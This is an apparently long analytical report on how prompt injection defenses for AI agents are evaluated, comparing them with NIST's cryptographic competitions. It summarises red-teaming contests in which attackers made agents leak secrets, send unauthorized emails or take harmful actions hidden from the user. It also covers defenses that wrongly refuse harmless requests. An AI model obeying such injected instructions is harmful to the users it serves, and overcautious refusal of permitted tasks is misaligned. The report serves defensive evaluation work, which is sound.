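An attacker can plant a false statement, with no instruction for a defense to detect, in a document that an assistant will consult to answer a question. When Geng and colleagues tested this, the assistant gave the attacker's answer 81 percent of the time without a defense, 81 percent with PIGuard and 58 percent with SecAlign++. Whether this counts as prompt injection or ordinary disinformation is debatable, but the user gets the wrong answer either way. A report should state whether its attack success rate includes such cases.

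### Errors in grading

A person or a program has to decide whether each attack succeeded. Even when software decides, as in AgentDojo, the scenarios can contain mistakes. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo before their experiment, which included fixing bugs in its standard scenarios. According to *Gray Swan*, an online profile of the testing company, Gray Swan and Anthropic also found and corrected grading errors in the company's Agent Red Teaming benchmark while testing Mythos Preview.

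When success depends on the meaning of an answer, testers often have another language model grade it. Geng and colleagues checked 100 of their grader's decisions by hand and found that 98 were right. That is accurate enough to distinguish an 86 percent success rate from a 21 percent one, but not 1 percent from 2 percent.

Suppose the grader recognizes a share s of real successes and wrongly marks a share f of failed attacks as successes. If the true rate is p, the measured rate will be

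ps + (1 − p)f.

If the grader wrongly counts 2 percent of failed attacks as successes (f = 2 percent), a perfect defense will appear to fail 2 percent of the time. A grader that misses half of the real successes will make a weak defense appear to fail half as often as it does.

Geng and colleagues ran their grader on answers produced with no attack present. On average, it still counted about 1 percent of them as successful attacks, because some of the legitimate tasks resembled the injected ones. This check takes little effort, and any tester can copy it. When a defense has a very low attack success rate, people can also read every recorded success, along with a random sample of the recorded failures.

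### The cost to legitimate use

In PIArena's averages, the detector Attention Tracker let through no more than 1 percent of any type of attack. It also reduced the average utility score on harmless inputs from 74 to 15 percent, so the assistant was secure mainly because it did little. Testers need to measure utility both without attacks, to show how much the defense interferes with normal work, and under attack, to show whether the agent can ignore an injection and still finish the user's task. A defense that stops work whenever it finds something suspicious may do well on the first measure and badly on the second. It would also let an attacker disable the assistant by sending it suspicious emails.

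An average across all tasks can hide which kinds of tasks a defense disrupts. When Narisetty and colleagues re-tested Progent, it cut the share of office tasks completed under attack by about half, from 56.3 to 28.5 percent. It brought no measured gain in security there, because no attack on those tasks succeeded even without a defense. On the banking tasks, it reduced successful attacks from 19.0 to 1.9 percent without reducing the number of tasks completed. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

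Training a model to resist injections can also reduce its performance on ordinary tasks. When He et al. trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy its own correct actions on inputs containing RL-Hammer's injections, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 40.21 to 15.46 percent. Such losses are not inevitable, since their own method slightly raised Qwen3-4B's score, from 61.86 to 64.95 percent.

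The main drawback of detectors is that they reject some harmless inputs. Even at a low rate, these false alarms can far outnumber the attacks caught, because real attacks are rare in most mailboxes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that PromptGuard 2 rejected 7.4 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. If it did the same with email, and one message in 1,000 contained an attack, it would reject about 74 harmless messages for each attack it caught, and users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

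Detectors reject more harmless text when it looks like an attack. Li and colleagues tested 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in injections. ProtectAIv2 rejected 53.9 percent of them, compared with 13.8 percent of ordinary harmless prompts, and Lakera Guard rejected 58.5 percent, compared with 9.1 percent. These gaps exaggerate the effect of the words, because the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. When the researchers removed the words from the same 113 prompts, ProtectAIv2's rejection rate fell by 30 percentage points, Lakera Guard's fell by 11, and PromptGuard 2's fell from 11.5 to 1.7 percent. People who work in computer security use such words every day and are likely customers for these products.

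Models trained to resist injections can make a related mistake. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused 6 percent of the first questions and 90 percent of the second, while the model without this training refused 0.5 and 4 percent. StruQ may have taught the model to treat the second question as an injected request. This is a serious fault in an assistant whose users often ask for two things at once.

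### What a credible evaluation reports

A buyer should expect the following from any evaluation of a prompt injection defense:

- The exact versions of the model and the defense, the date of the test, and which safeguards were on.
- The threat model, including whether the attacker knew the defense and whether they could revise the attack after seeing responses. He and colleagues suggest calling these "defense-adaptive" and "iterative-adaptive" attackers, because "adaptive" alone can mean either.
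- The number of successes and the number of trials for each kind of agent and each kind of harm, with a clear statement of whether a trial is an attempt or a scenario.
- The success rate after one attempt, after ten, and so on up to a limit that the testers set in advance.
- The same attacker's results against the undefended system.
- An upper bound wherever no attack succeeded, along with the number of distinct attack strategies.
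- Results on at least one benchmark that the developers did not use while building the defense, and on material like the buyer's own.
- The share of legitimate tasks completed with and without the defense, both under attack and not, and any added delay, computing cost or requests for approval.
- The false alarm rate on ordinary material and on harmless material that resembles an attack.
- The grader's error rate on a sample that people checked, and the success rate it records when there is no attack.
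- The harms that the test did not cover.

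## How cryptography decides which ciphers to trust

An evaluation can report everything on that list and still not show a buyer whether a better attacker would have succeeded. Cryptographers have faced this problem for much longer. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Nobody can test every possible way of reading the message without the key, so NIST has chosen several of its most important algorithms through public competitions, in which experts from many countries spend years trying to break one another's designs.

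### Public design, secret key

These competitions follow Kerckhoffs's principle, under which only the key has to stay secret. A popular cipher's design won't stay secret for long, because manufacturers put the cipher into millions of phones and bank cards that anyone can buy and take apart. A user can replace a leaked key, but if security depended on a secret design, a leak would mean replacing every device.

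Publishing the design therefore does little harm, and it lets outsiders look for flaws before anyone relies on the cipher. NIST's *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for a New Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (2007), the call for one of these competitions, excluded classified and proprietary entries. It also required designers to explain where every constant in their algorithm came from, to make it harder to hide a trapdoor.

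Designers are poor judges of their own ciphers because they have already dealt with every attack they could think of, so any remaining flaw is one they missed. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker et al., 2001) describes several such mistakes. Outsiders disproved one of the IBM team's estimates for its cipher MARS and showed that a central table in the design lacked properties the team had required. Mistakes can also make a cipher look weaker than it is. The designers of Twofish reported an attack on a reduced version of their own cipher, then found that it didn't work.

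*Cryptographic Competitions* (Daniel J. Bernstein, 2023) gives a more damaging example. The designers of Rijndael, the cipher that became AES, wrongly said that its table lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks, which deduce a key from how long a device takes to use it, and NIST agreed. The mistake still causes security problems.

### What counts as a break

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, so an attacker who tries them one by one will need about 2^127 attempts on average. This method works against any cipher, so a designer can promise only that no other method takes less computation. Cryptographers call a cipher broken when somebody finds an attack that takes less computation than its stated security level, even if nobody could carry the attack out. An attack that took 2^100 operations would break a cipher with a stated level of 2^128, although a machine performing a billion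 billion operations a second would need about 40,000 years to finish.

NIST included this definition in its 2007 call for hash functions. A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short digest of n bits, which software can sign in place of the message. If a forger finds two messages with the same digest, called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Trying about 2^(n/2) messages will produce a collision in any hash function, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of messages. NIST therefore asked for collision resistance of about n/2 bits and said it would treat any result showing that an entry fell short as a serious attack. It judged separately whether the attack was practical and which applications it affected.

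The strict definition gives users early warning, because attacks tend to improve. When the hash function MD5 appeared in 1992, its designer conjectured that a collision would take 2^64 operations. Cryptanalysts, who study how to break such schemes, raised concerns years before anyone publicly disproved the conjecture in 2004. The definition also avoids arguments over how much computing power an attacker might have. It doesn't help if the stated level is too low from the start, as with the older US standard DES, whose 56-bit keys were so short that attackers could try them all.

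Cryptanalysts estimate a security margin for a cipher that nobody has broken. Most ciphers repeat the same scrambling step, or round, many times. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds, and the margin is the gap between the largest number of rounds they can break and the full number. The table shows the margins of the five AES finalists in 2000, according to Nechvatal and colleagues.

| Cipher | Full number of rounds | Most rounds attacked | NIST's view of the margin |
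|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 core rounds | 11 | High |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 7 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 14 | 9 | Adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | High |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | High |

These numbers are only a rough guide. A round of one cipher may do twice as much scrambling as a round of another, and the attack on 11 rounds of MARS first removed its 16 outer mixing rounds. Most of the attacks would also have been impossible to run. The one on seven rounds of Rijndael with a 128-bit key needed the encrypted form of nearly every possible block of data. Nechvatal and colleagues add that the measure is biased against ciphers that attract more scrutiny, so a cipher may have a wide margin partly because fewer people have tried to break it.

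### How NIST chose AES

NIST announced in January 1997 that it would develop a new encryption standard. It gathered public comments on the criteria, held a workshop, and formally called for entries in September. Every entry had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks, accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and be public and free to use worldwide. Security was the most important criterion, followed by cost, which included speed and memory. Since NIST set these rules before it saw the entries, it could not easily tailor them to a favorite.

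In August 1998 NIST published 15 entries from 12 countries and asked cryptographers worldwide to analyze them. Entrants had a reason to help, since every break removed a rival. By Bernstein's count, five of the 15 were publicly broken within 12 months. Dworkin (1999) reports that nearly 200 researchers met in Rome in March 1999 to discuss the results. That August, NIST chose five finalists.

The second round of analysis lasted about nine months. Researchers submitted 37 papers for a third conference in April 2000. NIST also received 136 sets of comments on the finalists and posted them all online. Nobody found an attack on the full version of any finalist. Nechvatal and colleagues concluded that all five seemed secure enough, but said that estimating how secure they were was "largely guesswork", as it is for any unbroken cipher.

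On October 2, 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST considered all five finalists adequate on security, so its reasons were mostly practical. Rijndael ran fast on many kinds of hardware and software, needed little memory, and switched keys quickly. NIST also thought it was among the easiest to protect against attacks that measure a device's timing or power use.

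NIST rejected several proposals while choosing the Advanced Encryption Standard. Its team decided against scoring the finalists numerically because commenters could not agree on how to weight the criteria. Some commenters wanted to add rounds to Rijndael, but the team kept the version that people had already analyzed and tested for speed. It also declined to name a backup cipher because manufacturers expected customers to require them to implement both ciphers.

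### SHA-3 and the post-quantum process

NIST opened the competition for a new hash function, SHA-3, in November 2007. Cryptanalysts had found collisions in several older functions, and NIST wanted an alternative in case its current family, SHA-2, was broken too. It asked for weakened versions of each entry so that analysts could measure the security margin, meaning how far the full version was from being broken. It allowed no changes during the first round, so that analysts could study fixed designs, but it allowed small repairs before the second round.

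NIST accepted 51 entries, narrowed them to 14 and then to five, and chose Keccak in October 2012. According to Bernstein, NIST acknowledged that analysts had studied Keccak in slightly less depth than three of the other finalists. But Keccak works on different principles from SHA-2, so a single discovery is unlikely to break both. Because SHA-2 was to remain in use, that difference was a sensible reason to accept a little less scrutiny.

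In December 2016 NIST began a larger process to replace the public-key methods that computers now use to agree on keys and sign messages. A big enough quantum computer could break those methods, so NIST asked for replacements that would withstand one. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST received 82 entries and accepted 69. NIST kept 26 in January 2019 and 15 (seven finalists and eight alternates) in July 2020. In July 2022 it selected Kyber for agreeing on keys, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. Four others went on to another round of study, and NIST dropped the remaining seven.

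NIST then called for additional signature schemes to avoid depending on too few mathematical ideas. In May 2026, it sent nine of the submissions to a third round (NIST, 2026).

### Two late breaks

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of the seven post-quantum finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, published an attack that recovered a key for Rainbow's lowest security level in a weekend on a laptop, and NIST dropped the scheme.

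SIKE got further. It grew out of a 2011 method for agreeing on keys, and Cloudflare and Google had used it in a large-scale experiment. Supporters advertised it as "a decade unscathed". In July 2022 NIST kept it for the fourth round and called it an attractive candidate because of its small keys. Within weeks, two teams independently broke it. Bernstein reports that a later version of the attack took 11 seconds to break the largest SIKE keys, which the designers had meant to withstand 2^256 operations.

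NIST had standardized neither scheme, so the process worked as intended, but the timing was also lucky. Rainbow was among the designs NIST considered closest to ready, and NIST might have approved it if the process had ended a year earlier.

SIKE also shows the limits of a security margin. Extra rounds or longer keys help when attacks improve gradually, but SIKE's longer keys made almost no difference once someone found a flaw in its structure. Experts had warned about SIKE earlier, as they had about MD5, and a selection committee could weigh such warnings before anyone has an attack. It would have to weigh them carefully because, as Bernstein points out, competitors have an incentive to raise superficial doubts about one another's designs.

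A break doesn't always discredit related designs. The nine signature schemes still under study include UOV, on which Rainbow was built, and SQIsign, which uses the same branch of mathematics as SIKE.

### What a security proof adds

SIKE had a valid security proof. Such proofs are usually reductions, which show how to turn any successful attack on a scheme into a way of solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Suppose the reduction turns an attack that takes time t into a solution that takes time c × t. If nobody can solve the problem in less than time T, then every attack must take at least T/c. SIKE's problem turned out to be easy, so T was small and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

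A reduction is still valuable because it rules out every attack that doesn't also solve the underlying problem, including attacks nobody has imagined, and lets cryptanalysts concentrate on that one problem. NIST (2016) says it will ask for such proofs when it solicits algorithms. In the post-quantum process, it encouraged but did not require them. AES has no reduction to a well-known hard problem, so confidence in it comes from failed attempts to break it.

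The proof leaves open whether the problem is hard, and no one has proved hardness for the problems that practical schemes use. Ornes (2023) notes in *Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption* that encryption schemes no quantum computer could crack "might not exist".

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the factor c. If solving the problem takes 2^128 operations and c is 2^40, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^88 operations.

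A proof also covers only the kind of attacker described in its definition of security. For general-purpose encryption, NIST asked that an attacker be unable to tell which of two known texts an encrypted message contains, even if the attacker can have any other encrypted message decrypted. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't cover attackers who time the device or measure its power use. Some proofs also treat a component, such as a hash function, as perfectly random, which no real component is.

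### Dual EC DRBG and the rules that followed

NIST has also approved algorithms without a competition, and one of them became its best-known failure. In 2006 it included a random number generator called Dual EC DRBG in its guidelines. Software makes keys from the output of such generators, so anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys. Dual EC DRBG used two fixed constants. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out publicly that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that made the output predictable, but NIST left the generator in its guidelines.

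In 2013 the press reported on leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Bernstein cites budget papers that describe a quarter-of-a-billion-dollar-a-year program that aimed, among other things, to influence standards for commercial cryptography. Schneier (2023), a cryptographer who helped design Twofish, states that the NSA put a backdoor in Dual EC. NIST withdrew the generator.

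NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* describes the review that followed. NIST began the review in November 2013, and its outside advisory committee appointed a panel of experts, who each wrote a report. The experts identified procedural weaknesses that had allowed Dual EC to be standardized. In its own report, in July 2014, the committee "strongly encourages" open competitions where appropriate. After two drafts and two rounds of public comment, NIST published its new rules in March 2016 as NISTIR 7977.

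The rules contain nine principles: transparency, openness, balance, integrity, technical merit, global acceptability, usability, continuous improvement, and respect for intellectual property. Under integrity, NIST promises not to knowingly misrepresent or conceal security properties, and to make every effort to stop other organizations' contributions from weakening a standard. Technical merit calls for a precise, formal statement of what an algorithm is supposed to withstand, supported by published cryptanalysis. NIST also acknowledged a possible tension between its mission and those of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and said it makes its own decisions.

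Outsiders can check whether NIST publishes drafts and answers comments, but not whether a contributor secretly works for an intelligence agency. NISTIR 7977 itself calls formal procedures "necessary but insufficient". It also doesn't require a competition for every standard.

A competition would not necessarily have prevented NSA influence. DES came from a public call in 1973. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Bernstein, the agency wanted a cipher strong enough to resist most attackers but "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature". It worked with IBM on the design before IBM submitted it, and pressed for a 48-bit key where IBM had planned 64 bits, before they settled on 56. IBM's project leader later said publicly that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire".

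Bernstein tried to make such interference harder in CAESAR, a competition he organized from 2013 for ciphers that also detect tampering. Entrants had to explain their design choices, discuss how someone could hide a weakness in a cipher like theirs, and state that they had not done so. A dishonest entrant could lie in that statement, but would also have to invent reasons for the design choices that experts might see through.

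### How far competitions reduce the risk

Bernstein complains that few people have studied how much safety competitions provide. He argues that they leave too little time for analysis, spread too few experts over too many designs, and reward speed over caution. But he doesn't want to abolish them, and says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a competition.

The European contest eSTREAM illustrates the first two problems. Its organizers asked analysts to concentrate on ten of the 27 designs in its second phase. F-FCSR was not one of the ten, but it still became one of the eight recommended ciphers. Researchers then showed how to break it using 13 megabytes of its output, and the organizers removed it five months after announcing their selection.

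Even the AES finalists may have received less attention than their fame suggests. NESSIE, a European project that assessed ciphers at the time, called the effort spent on their security "very limited" and compared it with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES. A competition attracts analysts, but it also attracts designs that would not otherwise exist, so Bernstein doubts that each design gets more attention than it would have received without the competition.

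Bernstein's main example of selection for speed is NIST's choice of Rijndael over Serpent. NIST said that security mattered most and gave Serpent the higher margin, yet all its complaints about Serpent concerned performance. Serpent was slow largely because its designers had been cautious. Bernstein estimates that 12 of its 32 rounds would resist known attacks that take fewer than 2^128 operations. With 12 rounds, Serpent would need about 75 elementary operations per bit of data, while Rijndael would need eight rounds and about 160 operations per bit. By that measure, Serpent was the more efficient design and lost because it included more protection. Bernstein writes that he limited his own cipher, Salsa20, to 20 rounds because of what had happened to Serpent, and eSTREAM then recommended it with 12.

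NIST's report on AES partly answers this criticism. If all five finalists were secure enough, and the security margin was an unreliable measure, it was reasonable to decide on other grounds. Speed can also improve security, because people leave slow encryption switched off. Bernstein himself gives the example of Android, which began requiring phones to encrypt their storage in 2015 but exempted cheaper ones on which AES was too slow. Google began enabling encryption on those phones in 2019, using a faster cipher. Still, the standard did not offer Serpent's extra protection to buyers who could have accepted a slower cipher.

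A more heated dispute concerns Kyber-512, the smallest version of the key-agreement scheme that NIST selected in 2022. NIST holds that it is at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. Bernstein says that NIST exaggerated the difficulty of an attack by multiplying two numbers that it should have added. "We disagree with his analysis," NIST's Dustin Moody replied in the New Scientist article *Mathematician warns US spies may be weakening next-gen encryption*, adding that the question had no scientifically certain answer. Bernstein's *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* (2022) quotes an earlier message in which Moody wrote that Kyber-512 was unlikely to fall below the required level "barring major improvements in cryptanalysis". Bernstein's *NIST's criteria for attack-cost metrics* (2023) records that by November 2023 NIST had refused to answer a further set of questions,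 which it believed were not "being asked in good faith".

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Bernstein had helped design a rival scheme that NIST dropped, and NIST was defending its own calculation. Neither claims that anyone has broken Kyber-512. They disagree about the computing resources that publicly known attacks would need. The Kyber team itself could estimate these only to within 30 bits, or a factor of about a billion, so stated security levels are less exact than they look.

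Bernstein also offers a simple way to estimate how much a design's survival is worth. Let p(m) be the share of designs that somebody publicly breaks within m months, and p(∞) the share that somebody will eventually break. If a competition picks at random from the designs still unbroken after 36 months, the chance that its winner is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

Suppose that out of 1,000 designs, researchers break 100 in the first 36 months and ten more by month 180. A committee that chose at random from the 900 designs unbroken at month 36 would have at least a 10 in 900 chance, or about 1.1 percent, of picking one that later fails. These numbers are invented, and a real committee doesn't choose at random. Its judgment might lower the risk, but favoring the fastest designs might raise it if those are more likely to fail late. Bernstein points out that cryptographers worry about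 far less likely events, such as a user picking a weak key by chance, but don't measure this risk.

The formula measures survival in months, but survival is evidence of security only to the extent that skilled people have tried to break the cipher. A cipher that nobody has examined will survive indefinitely, even if it is weak. Each serious attempt that fails makes a flaw less likely, especially if the attackers have different expertise and a reason to succeed, but the next attackers may have an idea or a tool that earlier ones lacked.

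The public record also leaves out attacks that their discoverers keep secret. The makers of Flame, malware discovered in 2012, had been exploiting MD5 collisions since at least 2010 with an unpublished technique. CAESAR ran for about six years. Nothing had publicly gone wrong with any of its winners in the 43 months after it ended, but Bernstein writes that there is still no guarantee that cryptanalysts have had enough time to find the best attacks.

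## Whether public competitions can do the same for prompt injection defenses

The case for trusting a cipher that has come through a public competition rests on five premises: everyone agrees in advance on what counts as a break, the design stays fixed long enough for people to study it, analysts can measure the resources an attack requires, enough skilled people try to find an attack, and designs that survive this scrutiny mostly stay secure afterward. If these premises held for prompt injection defenses, a buyer could trust the winner of a contest about as much as a bank trusts AES. Researchers have already held several contests on image classifiers and language models, and the results show where the comparison with ciphers fails.

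### Two forerunners from image classification

In 2017 Google Brain organized a contest for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that teams entered 107 defenses and 156 attacks in the final round. The organizers used every attack to alter 5,000 secret images, then ran every defense on the altered images. Attackers could not see or query the defenses.

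The organizers ranked the defenses by average accuracy over all the attacks. The winner, from Tsinghua University, labeled 95 percent of the altered images correctly on average, but only 12 percent of those from the attack that worked best against it. The defense with the highest worst-case accuracy, 54 percent, finished 24th. The ranking should have used worst-case accuracy, because a real attacker would choose the most effective attack.

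About six months later, Athalye and Carlini gave an existing attack full access to the winning defense and cut the defense's accuracy to zero (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2018). *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper from a follow-up contest, notes that defenses that randomly resized each image also failed against fully informed attackers. It adds that both kinds of defense had done well at resisting attacks prepared without access to them, which is what the contest tested.

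*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter contest. A classifier would have to tell birds from bicycles and could decline to answer when unsure. Attackers would get its code and the trained model, and could submit any picture. A single confident mistake on a picture that every human judge found obvious would break the defense. Half the prize money would go to attackers, in small awards for beating a defense that nobody had beaten before. The other half would go to the first defense to survive for 90 days after the organizers put a prize on it. The contest would have no closing date. Each week the organizers would publish the new attacks, and every later entry would have to withstand them.

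### The contests on language models

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest between attackers and designers of prompt injection defenses at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Each defense had to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret to the person typing, so the contest covered only direct injection. A defense consisted of instructions to the model and two filters on its answers, one in ordinary code and one that used a language model. Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defenses, of which 44 passed a test of whether the chatbot was still useful. Attackers didn't see the designs, but they could practice as much as they liked before a scored round with limited tries. The three best attacks and the three best defenses won cash and a travel grant. Only 4 percent of the 137,063 conversations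 revealed a secret, but attackers got past every defense at least once.

A contest by a team mainly from Microsoft came closer to the email case. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), contestants sent an email to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorized message. The organizers chose the defenses themselves: Spotlighting, Microsoft's commercial injection detector, a language model acting as a judge, a detector called TaskTracker that examines activity inside the model, and a combination of all four. Contestants knew how each defense worked but didn't know some details, such as the exact instructions to the model. Prize money depended on how hard a level was and how early a team solved it.

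The main phase ran for eight weeks from December 2024. The organizers then strengthened the defenses in response to the attacks and ran a second phase for five weeks. The two phases drew 839 participants and 461,640 attempts. Fewer than 1 percent of attempts in the main phase succeeded, and in the second phase nobody got past the full combination of defenses on GPT-4o-mini.

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a larger contest with 22 language models, 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Some scenarios tested jailbreaks, in which contestants typed directly to the agent to try to obtain prohibited material.

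Gray Swan's next contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, tested only injections hidden in material that an agent reads. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its answer to the user. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model. Contestants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

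The Arena has since become a regular event. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding flaws. The bounty covers indirect injections against production agent harnesses, the software that connects models to their tools. Reflection, one of several AI companies sponsoring the bounty, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind to date.

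The table compares what the five completed contests put under test.

| Contest | Under test | Who chose or supplied it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | 107 image defenses | Their designers | No entry kept more than 54% accuracy against every attack |
| SaTML 2024 | 44 chatbot defenses | Their designers | None |
| LLMail-Inject | Four defenses and their combination | The organizers | The combination, on one model in the second phase |
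| Gray Swan 2025 | 22 models | AI companies | None |
| Arena, first round | 13 models | AI companies | None |

Only the SaTML contest let designers submit prompt injection defenses for others to attack, as cryptographers submit ciphers. The two Gray Swan contests tested models as their developers supplied them. In the Arena, the organizers asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. The results therefore show how well training had prepared each model, and are of little use to a buyer judging a filter or a rule-enforcing system that someone might add. One of the 13 models, Meta's SecAlign-70B, was a published defense, and Meta advised on how to run it. None of these contests has led to a standard.

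### Two findings from the Arena

The models differed sharply in how well they resisted attacks, and their general ability did not predict the differences. Attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8 percent of the time.

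Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was −0.31, so science scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in attack success. With so few models, this correlation could be due to chance, but the true relationship could also be stronger. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability. A buyer therefore can't rely on a high general benchmark score in place of a security test.

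After the contest, the organizers also tested which attacks carry over from one model to another by running 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

Some of this asymmetry is expected, because most attacks work on weak models and few work on strong ones. But attacks that had worked on robust models also tended to do better than other attacks against the same weak targets. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more general weakness to work on a strongly trained model. If so, developers will learn very little from testing a defense on attacks collected from weaker systems.

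### What would count as a break

A successful attack on an agent with tools is fairly easy to define, as Rando and colleagues accept. In 39 of the Arena's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action.

It is harder to say when a defense has failed than when a cipher has, because language models have no stated security level. The statement that contestants broke every model therefore applies equally to Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before a contest for defenses began, entrants would have to commit to a claim, such as a maximum success rate for an attacker with a given amount of knowledge and number of tries.

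*On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) helps explain why cryptographers can agree on such claims. The paper compares the unproven assumptions and adjustable numbers that different fields of computing rely on. A cryptographic assumption states that a particular mathematical problem is hard. The assumption is true or false whatever people use it for, and anyone who solves the problem efficiently refutes it. Cryptographers can also choose keys long enough to resist the strongest attacker they expect, so in principle one choice can be "good enough" for everybody. Judson and Feigenbaum call this quality exceptionally rare.

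Their contrasting example from machine learning is how large a change to an image a classifier should resist. Resisting larger changes gives more protection but lowers accuracy, and no calculation can show which size is right. Buyers of prompt injection defenses face a similar choice between protection and usefulness, so a contest with a single winner would serve only some of them.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on narrow, formally defined problems, where they can measure that progress. They doubt that anyone can easily define a standard problem of this kind for prompt injection, because attackers can write whatever they like. Action-level defenses may provide one. A designer could claim that no file will ever go to an address outside an approved list, whatever the model reads. A single attack that sent a file to any other address would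 disprove this claim, no matter how the attacker found it.

### A target that keeps changing

NIST gave analysts years to study designs that changed little or not at all. Language models don't stay current for that long. By the time the Arena's results came out in March 2026, Anthropic had released the successor to Opus 4.5. Organizers can keep an old model available, but customers will want to use the defense with a new one, where it may perform very differently. Rules in ordinary code are easier to keep unchanged, though their effect on legitimate work still depends on the model.

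A public contest can change the models it tests. Rando and colleagues point out that developers often patch their models against specific attacks soon after someone reports them. This protects users, but when an old attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more secure or only recognizes that attack.

### Cost, effort and survival

Contest organizers can measure the effort an attack takes by counting attempts, much as cryptanalysts count computing operations. In the main phase of LLMail-Inject, teams that eventually beat the commercial detector made 89 attempts on average before their first success, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the language-model judge. The number of attempts varied enormously between teams. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded, so they probably understate the effort needed to beat the harder defenses.

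Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams that succeeded at each level. On the level where the attacker had to extract a financial figure from GPT-4o-mini, 60 percent of the teams that tried got past the commercial detector, 32 percent got past the judge, and 17 percent got past the full combination. A buyer can use these percentages to compare defenses, but not to estimate how long a defense would hold against a better team.

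Even the number of attempts depends on how the organizers count. About 3.4 percent of all attempts succeeded in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, but the organizers reported an average success rate of 12.7 percent because they counted by session. That average was 27.1 percent for indirect injections alone.

Prize money is another rough measure of cost. In both Gray Swan contests, it came to less than $5 per successful attack. By contrast, Judson and Feigenbaum report that the researchers who broke SIKE could claim a $50,000 prize from Microsoft. The comparison is loose, since contestants could reuse one good attack many times and a cipher needs to be broken only once. Still, it suggests that successful injections were cheap to obtain in 2025.

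These contests attracted more people than the 1999 AES conference, which drew nearly 200 researchers. But contestants worked for weeks or months, while cryptographers had years, and a few contestants had a large effect on the results. One Arena participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Without that participant, several models might have looked safer.

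Like the AES competition, the SaTML contest gave teams a reason to attack one another's designs, because they could both defend and attack. Two of the three teams with winning defenses also had winning attacks. Participants in the Gray Swan contests had no defenses of their own in the running, so they needed prizes to motivate them.

The premise that defenses that survive a competition stay secure has the least support. The NIPS winner lasted about six months. In the Arena, the number of successful attacks against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The combination that survived the second phase of LLMail-Inject is more encouraging, but it faced only five weeks of attacks. The organizers had also changed several parts of it at once, so they couldn't tell which changes had helped. Some cryptographic schemes,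 such as Rainbow and SIKE, were also broken late, but AES has had 26 years of scrutiny since NIST chose it.

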